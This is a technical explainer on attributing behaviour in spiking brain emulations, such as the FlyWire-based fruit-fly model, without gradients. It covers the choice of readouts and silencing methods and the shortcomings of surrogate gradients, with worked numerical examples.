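# Interpreting spiking brain emulations when gradients are unavailable

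## Why gradient-based tools fail on a spiking brain simulation

A brain emulation is a computer simulation meant to reproduce one particular brain's activity, neuron by neuron, from its measured wiring. The wiring comes from a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses (contact points) between them. Researchers make this map by tracing neurons through electron-microscope images of very thin slices of tissue. Neurons communicate mostly in spikes, brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses. In a spiking emulation, each simulated neuron likewise either fires or doesn't fire at any given moment.

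Attribution means scoring each component of a network by how much it contributed to some result. This result, called the readout, must be a number computable from a run (one forward simulation, for a stated length of simulated time), such as how many times a certain motor neuron fired in one second.

Advocates have proposed emulated brains as minds that people could inspect. Eon Systems (2026), a San Francisco company that works on fly emulations, says a successful human "upload" would be editable and would keep the person's values. But the best-known tools for inspecting artificial neural networks need a gradient, and a network of spiking neurons has no useful gradient.

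### What the tools compute

A gradient lists how fast the readout changes when each input, weight or internal activity changes slightly on its own. Each of these rates is a derivative. In an ordinary artificial network, the chain rule gives the derivative for a weight by multiplying the derivatives along each path from that weight to the readout, then adding the results over all paths. Backpropagation computes this for every parameter in a single pass backwards from the readout.

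Gradient-based tools are appealing mostly because that pass takes so little computation. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) compares several attribution methods on image and text classifiers, and notes that methods which alter one input feature at a time, rerunning the network each time, can take hours for a single image.

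A **saliency map** scores each input by the absolute value of the readout's derivative with respect to that input. One backward pass produces the whole map. Taking the absolute value hides whether an input raised or lowered the readout, which is why Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison.

**Integrated gradients** use an average of derivatives where a saliency map uses one. The analyst picks a baseline, often all zeros, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the derivative along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each input travelled:

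```
score_i = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂S/∂x_i along the line from b to x
```

Here S is the readout, x the actual input and b the baseline. Each sampled point on the line needs its own backward pass, but the scores add up exactly to the total change in the readout, S(x) − S(b). This property is called completeness. The same method works with weights in place of inputs.

**Activation patching** is an experiment in which the analyst makes two runs that differ (for example, a fly tasting sugar and a fly tasting water), replaces one component's activity in the first run with its activity from the second, and measures the change in the readout. It needs no derivative, but each component tested requires another run.

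**Attribution patching** approximates the same patching effects with less computation. It estimates each effect by multiplying the difference between the component's two activities by the readout's derivative with respect to that activity. One backward pass computes the derivatives for all components. This first-order estimate assumes that the readout changes linearly between the two activities, so its accuracy depends on how nearly that is true.

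An **attribution graph** is a diagram of a network's computation on one input. Its nodes are the inputs, the output and the internal features active in between, and the weight on each edge is one node's direct contribution to another. For language models, researchers compute these weights with backward passes, holding the network's nonlinear parts fixed at the values they took on that input.

So four of the five need backpropagation, and activation patching is the exception.

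### The neuron in the fly model

The obvious place to try these methods is the whole-brain fruit-fly model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). The model is based on the FlyWire connectome, a public map of an adult female fly's brain. Each of its 127,400 neurons is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage sums its inputs and decays towards rest. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and the voltage resets.

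```
dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T_m
dg/dt = −g / τ
g ← g + w      whenever a spike arrives from an upstream neuron
```

The variable v is the neuron's voltage, and g is its input drive, which jumps when a spike arrives and then fades. While g is above zero, it pulls the voltage up, and the leak term, −(v − V_rest), pulls it back toward V_rest. The weight w of a connection is its number of synapses times 0.275 mV, positive if the upstream neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory.

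| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting and reset voltage | −52 mV |
| Firing threshold | −45 mV |
| Membrane time constant, T_m | 20 ms |
| Synaptic time constant, τ | 5 ms |
| Weight per synapse | 0.275 mV |
| Delay from spike to effect | 1.8 ms |
| Refractory period after a spike | 2.2 ms |

The weight per synapse is the only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues took the other values from earlier modelling and recordings. They set the weight so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons were driven at 100 spikes per second, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, fired at roughly 80% of its maximum rate.

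Anyone reimplementing the model should follow its equations rather than its terminology. The paper's term for g is "conductance", but g is in millivolts and acts as an additive drive. After a neuron fires, its voltage resets and g returns to zero, which erases whatever remained of the input that caused the spike. This reset of g matters for the example below.

The model is a crude description of a fly. It has no neuromodulators, no direct electrical junctions between cells and no internal states such as hunger, and every neuron stays silent until something drives it. Shiu and colleagues do not trust its absolute firing rates. Still, of the 164 predictions they could check against experiments, many of them about the effects of silencing or stimulating a cell type, 91% held up. That is accurate enough to make it worth asking why the model behaves as it does.

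### One volley of spikes

Take one of these neurons at rest and send it a single synchronous volley, meaning spikes that arrive at the same instant through n excitatory synapses. The drive g jumps to 0.275n mV and starts to decay. Solving the equations gives the voltage's rise above rest, with t in milliseconds after the volley arrives:

```
rise(t) = (0.275 n / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))
```

The voltage rises to a peak of about 0.0433n mV, where n is the number of synapses, 9.2 ms after the input arrives, and then decays. The neuron fires only if the voltage rises 7 mV, from its resting value of −52 mV to the threshold of −45 mV. The peak is 6.97 mV with 161 synapses, which is too low, and 7.02 mV with 162, which makes the neuron fire.

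One group of touch-sensing neurons in the fly's antennae makes 103 synapses onto aBN1, a neuron in the circuit for antennal grooming. A simultaneous volley through all of them would raise aBN1's voltage by only about 4.5 mV, so spikes in this model tend to come from volleys that overlap in time or from several sources together. Adding up these inputs complicates the arithmetic, but the threshold remains just as sharp.

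If the volley comes through 170 synapses, the peak would be 7.36 mV, so the neuron fires once. It still fires once if every weight rises or falls by 1%. No volley can produce a second spike, however strong it is, because the first spike resets g to zero. The spike disappears only when the weights fall by about 4.9%. Plotted against weight, the spike count is a step from zero to one, so its derivative is zero at 170 synapses and undefined at the step.

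Spiking networks in general have this problem. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) notes that the derivative of a spike with respect to the neuron's voltage is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is ill defined. The paper is about training, where the chain rule multiplies the derivatives along each path, so a single zero makes that path's contribution zero. If every path from a component to the readout passes through a spiking neuron, as it does in the fly model, the component's whole gradient is zero. Depending on the software, the analyst gets either an error message or an array of zeros, which is worse because it looks like a result.

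The saliency map of the 170-synapse neuron is blank. Integrated gradients also fails on a path that scales all the weights from zero to their full values. The spike appears about 95% of the way along, but the derivative is zero at every point the analyst is likely to sample, so the scores add up to 0 even though the readout goes from 0 to 1. This violates completeness, the method's main advantage, which requires the scores to add up to the change in the readout.

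Attribution patching also fails. Suppose one upstream neuron supplies 20 of the 170 synapses and is silent in a second run. Patching its silence into the first run leaves 150 synapses and a peak of 6.50 mV, so the true effect is the loss of one spike. The first-order estimate of this effect is the change in the upstream neuron's activity times the gradient, which is zero, so the estimate is also zero.

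Attribution graphs work slightly better, at least for individual edges. Until the neuron spikes, its voltage is a sum of contributions, so an upstream neuron with 20 of the 170 synapses supplied 12% of the drive. But that share doesn't show whether the spike depended on the upstream neuron. Silencing one with eight synapses would leave 162, which is still enough for the spike, while silencing one with nine would prevent it, even though their shares of the drive are almost the same, at 4.7% and 5.3%.

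### The readout decides how bad the problem is

Whether a neuron's response is differentiable depends on which readout is used. Below threshold, the voltage changes smoothly with the weights. With 100 synapses, it peaks at 4.33 mV, and a 1% rise in the weights adds 0.04 mV. An analyst can therefore use ordinary derivatives to explain a neuron's voltage in a run where no spike intervenes.

The time of a spike also moves. With 170 synapses the voltage crosses the threshold about 6.5 ms after the volley arrives, and a 1% rise in the weights brings the crossing forward by about 0.2 ms, so spike times have derivatives of their own for as long as the spike exists. (A simulation that advances in fixed steps of 0.1 ms rounds those times to the nearest step, and one has to solve for the crossing to see the smooth change underneath.)

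Neuroscientists usually report averages over many runs. Shiu and colleagues, for example, drove their input neurons with random spikes, ran each experiment 30 times for one simulated second, and averaged the firing rates. Backpropagation through the individual runs cannot find the slope of such an average. In any single run, with its random input held fixed, the derivative of a spike count with respect to a weight is zero at nearly every value of the weight, so the average of those derivatives is also zero. But the average count does respond to a small change in weight. Across enough runs, there are some in which a neuron only just reached or only just missed the threshold, and a 1% change in weight alters the spike count in a few of them.

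The same is true of a whole brain. The fly's taste neurons connect to MN9 through several layers of cells with many thresholds, so MN9's spike count in a given run is flat almost everywhere and jumps in many places. The jumps contain everything an analyst would want to know about what drives the count. Gradients fail to measure influence here, but that is not evidence that the influence is small or ill defined.

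### What exists in late 2026

The largest brains anyone has emulated from a whole-brain connectome are fly brains. Later versions of the Shiu model use a newer release of FlyWire with about 139,000 neurons. In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, a single-author preprint, Asis (2026) ran 139,248 neurons with the parameters in the table above and checked the result against 13 benchmark findings from the original paper. The model reproduced eight fully and three partly, and failed to reproduce two. Asis also dropped every connection of fewer than five synapses and reversed the sign of 44 neurons' outputs, so the rerun was not a pure replication. Small modelling choices evidently change some of the emulation's behaviour, and they will therefore affect any attribution score computed from it.

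Maps of brain wiring are getting bigger. In September 2026, Google researchers Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons, in *A connectomics milestone*. A map is only the raw material for an emulation, though, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Januszewski and Jain write that modelling its 86 billion neurons "remains out of reach".

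Eon Systems' embodied fly did the most to bring fly emulation into the news. In March 2026 the company released a video in which a simulated fly walks towards food, stops to groom dust off its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is the fullest account of how it works. The system connects the Shiu model, which serves as the brain, to NeuroMechFly, a published physics simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 ms. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model computes a response, and the firing of a few chosen output neurons sets commands such as forward speed and turning.

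Eon's staff acknowledge several gaps in the demonstration. They chose by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect the body. They use only a handful of descending neurons, the cells that carry commands out of the brain, while a real fly has over a thousand. They call the visual input somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does. The walking comes from controllers that had already learned to imitate real flies. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this work in a real fly, and the demonstration simulates none of them.

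Within weeks, an experiment showed how little the walking proves. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington attached a nematode worm's connectome to a simulated fly body, trained the link between them, and got the body to walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, told the magazine that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

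None of the brain neurons made the Eon fly's legs step in the right order, so attributing the stepping order to any of them would be wrong. A readout taken from the brain model itself, such as MN9's firing rate, avoids this error.

According to the launch announcement, which Human Progress reposted, the brain model predicts motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure appears to come from one experiment in the 2024 paper, a screen of 106 cell types in which 101 predictions were right. Most of the correct predictions were that a cell type would have no effect on MN9. Excluding that screen, Shiu and colleagues put the accuracy at 84%.

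Since the male connectome came out, hobbyists have posted virtual flies that play video games and trade cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the source code behind these demonstrations and concluded that most of those he could trace do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, with a human brain as the long-term goal. For now, anyone who wants to test an attribution method on an emulation has only flies and small artificial spiking networks to work with.

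### Candidates to replace the gradient

An analyst can keep backpropagation but replace the spike's derivative with that of a smooth function, which gives a surrogate gradient. The analyst can also fit a separate differentiable model, called a proxy model, to the emulation's recorded activity and apply the usual tools to the proxy. A third option, which needs no derivatives, is to perturb the emulation directly by silencing, stimulating or replacing its components and running it again.

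## Stating the question: what to measure and what to change

Before using any of these methods, an analyst has to turn a loose question, such as why a fly extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar, into one they can answer with a simulation. This means choosing the readout, the unit to score, the value that replaces a unit's activity, and the time window. Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same emulation.

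### The readout

A spike count is the usual measure. Neurons in the fly model receive only spikes from each other, and experimenters can compare firing rates with recordings. But a count ignores timing and, in any single run, changes only by whole numbers.

The time of a neuron's first spike is a suitable measure for fast behaviours, but the analyst must decide what to record when the neuron never fires. Voltage changes even when inputs are too weak to cause a spike, so measuring it helps find neurons that almost fired. But a voltage change affects the rest of the fly model only if it alters the neuron's spikes.

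Most people want behaviour explained, which requires either a simulated body or an assumption about how firing relates to movement. Shiu and colleagues used MN9's firing rate as a proxy for lifting of the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis. Nobody knows the exact relation between the two, so they assumed that more firing makes lifting more likely. Eon's fly has a simulated body, but an attribution of its movements would also depend on the connection strengths that Eon's staff set by hand.

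Changing only the readout can change which neurons matter. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026, *ApproxBrain*) used a published simulation of fly walking that has 4,604 neurons and computes firing rates rather than spikes. They searched for small sets of neurons that could sustain the motor neurons' rhythm, always retaining the stimulated neuron and all 144 motor neurons. The search kept ten other neurons when the readout was the average strength of the rhythm, and four when it was the share of motor neurons with a rhythm. Three neurons were in both sets. Some of this difference may come from the search itself, which also found different sets for the same readout when restarted with new random seeds.

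### The unit

The smallest unit is a synapse. The fly brain has about 50 million of them, each far too weak to cause a spike alone, so silencing them one at a time would almost never change anything. Single neurons are more practical, and they are what the emulation simulates.

Cell types are a coarser unit. Researchers have sorted the fly's brain neurons into thousands of types, according to *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila*. Genetic tools for living flies often target a whole type, so a score for a type is easier to check in the laboratory.

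The drawback is that a type usually includes cells on both sides of the body. The walking circuit depends on three interneurons (cells between the input and the motor neurons), each of which has a partner of the same type on the other side. Mahdavi and colleagues swapped each interneuron for its partner, and the rhythm failed in all 32 tests, as it did when they removed the interneuron. The stimulus was on the left only, so the two partners had different roles, which a single score for the pair would not have shown.

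Changing a larger group together, such as all the sugar-sensing neurons, can reveal effects that no single neuron has, but it doesn't show which neurons matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and also testing the next larger and smaller units. For example, an analyst who finds an important cell type could silence its neurons individually.

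### Three ways to silence a neuron

"Silencing" a neuron can mean any of three interventions. Clamping holds its voltage at a fixed value, usually rest. Blocking its outgoing synapses lets it keep receiving input and firing, but its spikes don't reach other neurons. Deleting it removes the neuron and all its connections from the simulation.

In the Shiu model, all three have the same effect on every other neuron, because neurons influence each other only through spikes. They differ in their effect on the neuron itself. If an analyst blocks MN9's outgoing synapses, MN9 keeps firing, and a readout of its spike count doesn't change.

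The three come apart in an emulation with electrical junctions, which let current flow directly between neurons. Suppose neuron P receives a steady drive of 8 mV, enough to pass its 7 mV threshold. It has a junction with neuron Q, which receives 6 mV and never fires. If the junction is a quarter as strong as each neuron's leak, silencing Q gives these results:

| What the analyst does to Q | Voltage P approaches, above rest | Does P fire? |
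|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.67 mV | Yes |
| Blocks its outgoing synapses | 7.67 mV | Yes |
| Clamps it at rest | 6.40 mV | No |
| Deletes it | 8.00 mV | Yes, slightly faster |

When clamped, Q drains current from P, so Q looks essential to P's firing even though it was slightly reducing that firing before the clamp. Neurons that release transmitter without spiking cause a similar problem, because they may keep releasing it at a steady rate when clamped.

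### The replacement value

Silencing sets a neuron's activity to zero. The alternatives are its average activity and its activity in another run.

Zero is a natural activity level for a single neuron in the Shiu model, because the neuron is silent in a run where the fly tastes nothing. But silencing it while the neurons that normally fire with it keep firing may create a combination that no taste produces.

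Replacing input with its average causes a different problem in a spiking network. Suppose 170 synapses deliver ten synchronous volleys a second to a neuron, and each volley causes one spike. If the analyst spreads the same input evenly over time, it becomes a steady drive of about 2.3 mV, and the neuron never fires because the inputs no longer arrive together. The steady drive also brings the neuron closer to threshold, so a volley from elsewhere would need only 108 synapses to make it fire, compared with 162 for a neuron at rest.

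Replacing a neuron's activity with its activity from another run keeps the timing realistic, and the choice of run determines what the replacement tests. Shiu and colleagues drove the sugar and water pathways separately, each hard enough to make MN9 fire 40 times a second. Sugar activated 377 neurons and water activated 391, and 250 neurons were active in both runs. Many neurons would therefore stay active if their sugar activity were replaced with their water activity, so the replacement tests whether a neuron's sugar-specific activity matters. But MN9 fires equally often in both runs, so its spike count can't be the readout for a study of how the brain tells sugar from water.

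All of these values can add false information as well as remove true information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects spoofing and deletion. A spoofed component may make the rest of the network respond as if to some other input, or put it into a state that no input produces. Part of the drop in performance then comes from the false information, and the analyst could mistake it for the component's importance.

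To separate the two effects, Li and Janson looked for the constant value that did the least damage on average across many inputs. No constant carries information about the current input, so if one constant does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing. They tested this on the language model GPT-2-small, using sentences in which the model had to identify which of two people received an object. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as its average activity, and 17.7% as much as its activity on a randomly chosen input.

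The best constant has to do the least damage by definition, so the finding is the size of the gap. Nobody should carry those percentages over to a fly, but they are a good reason not to trust a single replacement value. (A later section covers a measurement of mismatched values in a fly vision model.)

Li and Janson found their constants by gradient descent, which a spiking emulation doesn't allow. An analyst can instead try several values that don't depend on the current input, choose the one with the smallest effect, and measure that effect again on fresh runs. Without the fresh runs, chance variation would make the smallest effect look smaller than it is.

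Neuroscientists have run into the same difficulty in living brains. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 ms apart. Temporarily silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug badly disrupted this skill, even though rats keep it after permanent damage to the same area.

The team then studied zebra finches to find out why. Temporarily silencing Nif, a brain area that excites the song-timing area HVC, reduced an adult's song to something like a young bird's babbling. But when the researchers destroyed Nif, the birds sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. In recordings from four birds, HVC's activity fell immediately after the damage and recovered over the following days. So HVC could produce the song without input from Nif, but not immediately after losing it.

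Otchy and colleagues reproduced this with a simulated chain of spiking neurons. Removing the Nif input left many neurons short of their thresholds, and activity often died out partway along the chain. Gradually adjusting the thresholds restored it. They could not rule out other explanations for the birds' recovery. Still, they distinguish a permissive input, which a circuit needs to work at all, from an instructive one, which supplies information the behaviour depends on.

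The Shiu model has fixed weights and thresholds, so it can't recover in this way. Silencing a neuron for a simulated week would still show only the immediate effect. A large score could mean that the neuron carries information about sugar, or only that it keeps another neuron close enough to threshold to respond.

### The time window

The analyst has to decide how long to silence a component and when to measure the readout. In the fly model, the effect of a 170-synapse volley takes about 8.3 ms to reach the next neuron, so three such steps take about 25 ms. A 10 ms window would mostly capture the effects of direct inputs, while a one-second window would also include longer paths and feedback loops. The longer window is better for explaining a behaviour, but it mixes what a neuron contributed with how the rest of the network reacted to losing it.

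The effect of silencing can also be measured after the silencing ends. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a mouse brain area that prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced it in one hemisphere, its activity was disturbed but recovered quickly. When they silenced both hemispheres, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse had to move. A readout taken only during the silencing would not have shown this difference.

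### Two groups that can each cause the spike

In this example, the 170-synapse neuron from the previous section has a second group of 170 synapses, and both groups, A and B, fire at the same instant. The neuron reaches its threshold 1.9 ms after the input arrives and fires once. If the analyst silences either group, the other still causes a spike, at 6.5 ms. If the analyst silences both, there is no spike.

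The table gives the results for A. Those for B are identical.

| Readout | Strengthen A by 1% (derivative) | Silence A | Silence A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes in the first 20 ms | No change | No change | One spike lost |
| Spikes in the first 5 ms | No change | One spike lost | One spike lost |
| Time of the spike | 0.012 ms earlier | 4.6 ms later | No spike to time |
| Peak voltage, with spiking switched off | 0.07 mV higher | 7.4 mV lower | 14.7 mV lower |

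With the 20 ms spike count, the derivative shows that a slight change to A wouldn't matter. Silencing A shows that the spike doesn't depend on A while B is working, because B is enough on its own. Silencing both shows that the spike depends on having at least one of them. An analyst who only silenced one group at a time would give both groups a score of zero, even though together they supply all of the neuron's input.

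Shortening the window to 5 ms makes each group essential, because one group alone takes 6.5 ms to cause a spike. Spike time has a nonzero derivative with respect to each group, but extrapolating from it predicts that silencing A will delay the spike by 1.2 ms, about a quarter of the true delay. The derivative and both kinds of silencing agree only for the voltage with spiking switched off, because the two groups' contributions then add.

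Real brains have this kind of redundancy too. Two areas of the primate brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, can each trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter*, a primer on silencing methods, reports that permanent loss of either area causes only temporary deficits, while loss of both causes lasting ones. Testing every pair of neurons in a fly brain would take billions of experiments, so a later section covers ways to find joint effects with fewer experiments.

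### A specification for the sugar response

An analyst can fill in the left column of this table for any behaviour. The right column shows an example for feeding, mostly following the silencing experiment by Shiu and colleagues.

| Item | Entry for the sugar response |
|---|---|
| Question | Which single neurons does MN9 need in order to respond normally to sugar, while all the others are working? |
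| Emulation | The Shiu model, with its published parameters |
| Stimulus | Random spikes in the left sugar-sensing neurons, at 50 and at 120 spikes per second |
| Readout | Spike count of the right MN9, which responds more strongly to sugar on the left |
| Unit | Single neurons, starting with the 200 most active during sugar stimulation |
| Never silence | The sugar-sensing neurons and MN9 |
| Kind of silencing | Block all outgoing synapses for the whole run |
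| Replacement value | Zero; for high-scoring neurons, also their activity in a water run |
| Time window | 1,000 ms from the start of the stimulus |
| Runs | 30 intact and 30 silenced at each stimulus rate, with the same random input in each pair |
| Score | Percentage change in the average readout, listed separately for each stimulus rate |
| Joint test | Silence all members of a cell type together |

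The scoring rule differs from that of Shiu and colleagues, who counted a neuron as required if silencing it cut MN9's firing to 80% or less of normal at any of eight stimulus rates from 50 to 120. Under their rule, an unimportant neuron has eight chances to look necessary through random variation.

The specification still needs both a low and a high stimulation rate. Shiu and colleagues found that silencing one neuron generally had the greatest effect at low rates, which suggests that stronger stimulation brings in more redundant paths. A neuron that scores highly at 50 spikes per second but near zero at 120 is therefore a good candidate for the joint test.

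## Surrogate gradients: replacing the derivative of a spike

Surrogate gradients allow backpropagation through a spiking emulation by replacing the derivative of a spike, which backpropagation can't use, with the derivative of a smooth function. This changes only the backward pass, so the emulation still runs with real spikes. Researchers developed the technique to train spiking networks, and it trains them well. Its weakness as an attribution method is that the scores depend on the smooth function, which the analyst chooses and which is not part of the emulation.

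### The procedure

Backpropagation through time treats every time step of a run as one layer of a very deep network. One simulated second of the fly model, in steps of 0.1 ms, becomes 10,000 layers. To score the components of that run, an analyst would do the following:

1. Run the emulation with real spikes, and save every neuron's voltage at every time step (which takes a lot of memory, as a later section explains).
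2. Compute the readout, such as MN9's spike count.
3. Work backwards from the readout with the ordinary chain rule. The weights, the leak and the decay of the input drive all have normal derivatives. Where the chain rule calls for the derivative of a spike with respect to voltage, use the smooth function's derivative at the saved voltage.
4. Multiply each derivative by the component's own value. For a synapse, this is its weight. For a neuron, it is the difference between its activity and its replacement value, with the products added up over all time steps.

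A popular substitute is the derivative of the fast sigmoid. Zenke and Ganguli (2018) used it in *SuperSpike* to train multilayer networks of integrate-and-fire neurons.

```
h = 1 / (b × |u − threshold| + 1)²
```

Here u is the neuron's voltage and h is the stand-in for the spike's derivative. h equals 1 at the threshold and shrinks on either side, and the slope parameter b sets how quickly it shrinks. Machine-learning papers usually scale voltage so that rest is 0 and the threshold is 1. The fly model's threshold is 7 mV above rest, so a typical published value of b = 10 corresponds to about 1.4 per mV.

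The result also depends on whether the backward pass includes the reset. A stronger input can make the neuron spike earlier, and the reset then erases the remaining input sooner. Most training software ignores this effect because training is often more stable without it, but an attribution that ignores it leaves out part of how the neuron works.

The score also depends on the time step. The backward pass sums the surrogate derivative h over all the time steps a neuron spends near its threshold. Halving the step doubles the number of terms, which roughly doubles the score for each spiking neuron on the path, unless the analyst scales h to match.

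### How the slope changes a score

The neuron with 170 synapses reaches a peak voltage 7.36 mV above rest, which is 0.36 mV above the threshold. If we ignore the reset and treat this peak as a single decision to fire or not, h is 0.54 with b = 1 per mV. With b = 10 per mV, h is 0.047, about 11.5 times smaller.

The volley contributes all 7.36 mV, so its score is 3.97 spikes at the first slope and 0.34 at the second, although the network is the same and silencing the volley removes exactly one spike in both cases. Setting b = 4.7 would make the score 1, but at that slope a volley through 200 synapses would score only 0.11, even though silencing it also removes one spike.

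The shape of the smooth function matters as well. Zenke and Vogels (2021), in *The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning for Instilling Complex Function*, compared three shapes. For the example neuron, which is d = 0.36 mV from its threshold, they give these values:

| Shape | Formula for h | b = 1 per mV | b = 10 per mV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sigmoid | 1 / (bd + 1)² | 0.54 | 0.047 |
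| Sigmoid | s(1 − s), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−bd)) | 0.24 | 0.025 |
| Piecewise linear | 1 − bd, or zero if that is negative | 0.64 | 0 |

Much of the drop from left to right is due to scale. Zenke and Vogels also tested the fast sigmoid multiplied by b, which gives 0.54 and 0.47 here. The ranking of the scores can change as well as their size, so an analyst can't always ignore the scale and rely on the ranking.

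Suppose the readout is the total number of spikes from two neurons. The first is the 170-synapse neuron, which fires. The second receives a volley through 140 synapses, peaks at 6.06 mV and doesn't fire. Upstream neuron P supplies 20 of the first neuron's 170 synapses, and upstream neuron Q supplies 60 of the second neuron's 140.

| Upstream neuron | Score at b = 1 | Score at b = 10 | Spikes lost if silenced |
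|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.47 | 0.040 | 1 |
| Q | 0.69 | 0.024 | 0 |

Q ranks above P at the shallow slope, even though silencing Q changes nothing, and P ranks above Q at the steep slope. Multiplying both scores by b, or by any other positive number, doesn't change their order.

Integrated gradients gave the example neuron a total attribution of 0 when it should have been 1. With the fast sigmoid, the total is 1.14 at b = 1 and 0.18 at b = 10. These totals are exact for the smooth curve, but the neuron follows a step function.

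### When a surrogate is a true derivative

Gygax and Zenke (2024) show in *Elucidating the Theoretical Underpinnings of Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* that a correct smooth function exists for a single noisy neuron.

The noisy neuron fires with a probability that rises smoothly with voltage and passes one half at the voltage where a noiseless neuron would start to fire. Its expected output is therefore a smooth function of the weights and has an ordinary derivative. A surrogate gradient equals this derivative if the smooth function it is derived from has the same shape and steepness as the neuron's firing probability.

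This gives the score a meaning, which for the example neuron would be the average number of extra spikes per extra millivolt. If the firing probability follows a sigmoid with a steepness of 1 per mV, the score is 0.24. At 5 per mV it is 0.60, and at 10 per mV it falls back to 0.25. Each score is correct for a neuron with the amount of noise that produces that steepness.

A neuron in the fly model has no firing noise, so the matching sigmoid is infinitely steep. Its derivative is as unusable as the spike's, zero away from the threshold and infinite at it. Any sigmoid with a usable slope therefore describes a noisier neuron than the one in the emulation.

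### Why the match fails in deeper networks

With two or more spiking neurons in a row, the surrogate gradient no longer equals the derivative of the expected output, even if every smooth function matches its neuron's noise. The chain rule multiplies one derivative per neuron, and Gygax and Zenke point out that the average of this product generally differs from the product of the averages, because each neuron's activity depends on the spikes it receives.

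To see how large the error can be, suppose the 170-synapse neuron has a noise steepness of 5 per mV, and one upstream neuron, with 20 of the synapses, fires in half of the runs. The 170-synapse neuron fires with probability 0.86 when the upstream neuron fires and 0.07 when it doesn't, so an upstream spike adds 0.79 spikes on average.

The surrogate gradient multiplies the slope of the firing probability, at the voltage the neuron reached in each run, by the upstream neuron's 0.87 mV. Averaged over many runs, this gives 0.41, about half the true effect, because a slope describes small changes and a spike arrives either in full or not at all.

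Gygax and Zenke did find a weaker justification for using surrogate gradients in deep networks. It comes from stochastic automatic differentiation, a way of differentiating programs that make random yes-or-no choices. In the smoothed version, the analyst runs the network once, records the spikes, and differentiates each layer's expected output given the spikes that the previous layer actually sent. For noisy spiking neurons, this is the same calculation as a surrogate gradient with a matching shape. The resulting gradient estimate is biased, as the 0.41 shows, but it varies much less from run to run than an estimate made by changing a weight slightly, rerunning the network and comparing the results.

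The error can also reverse the sign of a score. Gygax and Zenke tested this in a tiny network of smooth units, because a noiseless spiking network has no useful gradient to compare with. One unit feeds two others, through weights of 0.05 and 0.1. The unit with the input weight of 0.05 raises the output, and the other lowers it through an output weight of the same size. All the units have a steepness of 100, while the surrogate used a steepness of 25.

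In this network, the larger weight pushes the second unit onto the flat part of its curve, where small changes hardly affect it. The path that raises the output therefore has more influence. The shallower surrogate leaves out most of this flattening, so it gives more influence to the path with the larger weight, and the resulting gradient has the wrong sign. In an attribution, the same error would make a neuron that promotes feeding appear to suppress it. Such errors could occur in the fly model, which has excitatory and inhibitory routes to the same neurons, but nobody seems to have measured how common they are.

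Gygax and Zenke then tested whether a surrogate gradient is the true gradient of some other function, a smoothed version of the original. Adding up a true gradient along any closed loop through the space of weights gives zero, just as a walker who returns to the starting point has no net change in altitude. They added up the surrogate gradient around a circle, and the total was not zero. Using more and smaller steps did not remove the discrepancy, while the true gradient of the smooth network did give zero.

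This is a serious problem for integrated gradients because completeness requires the total to depend only on where the path starts and ends. With a surrogate in a deep network, two paths from the same baseline to the same weights can give different totals, so the answer also depends on the choice of path.

For networks without noise, like the fly model, Gygax and Zenke treat the surrogate gradient as a special case in which a single run replaces the average over many random runs. In one classification task, they compared the surrogate gradient's direction with the average over 100 noisy runs and found only a small deviation. This is mildly encouraging, but that average is biased, and the network had just 128 hidden neurons.

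### Why training tolerates a rough surrogate

Surrogate gradients have nonetheless worked in training. Zenke and Vogels trained networks to sort spike patterns into ten classes. Each of the 20 input neurons fired once per pattern, so the networks could use only spike timing. Zenke and Vogels tried three surrogate shapes and varied the slope and learning rate. All three shapes reached about the same best accuracy, and the fast sigmoid did so over a wide range of slopes. Only a constant h, which ignores voltage, did as badly as having no hidden layer.

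Training needs only a direction that reduces the network's errors on average. After each small change to the weights, the software runs the network again and computes a new direction, so a poor step does limited damage. If h is ten times too small throughout, a higher learning rate can make up for it. In attribution, the computed value is the final result, so no later step corrects errors in it.

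Gygax and Zenke trained a noisy and a noiseless network to turn the same input spikes into a picture of the Radcliffe Camera, a building in Oxford, with each of the 200 output neurons drawing one row of dots. Both succeeded, but the activity of their hidden neurons was visibly different. Good performance therefore shows that surrogate gradients can find a working network, but not that they correctly describe how any particular network works.

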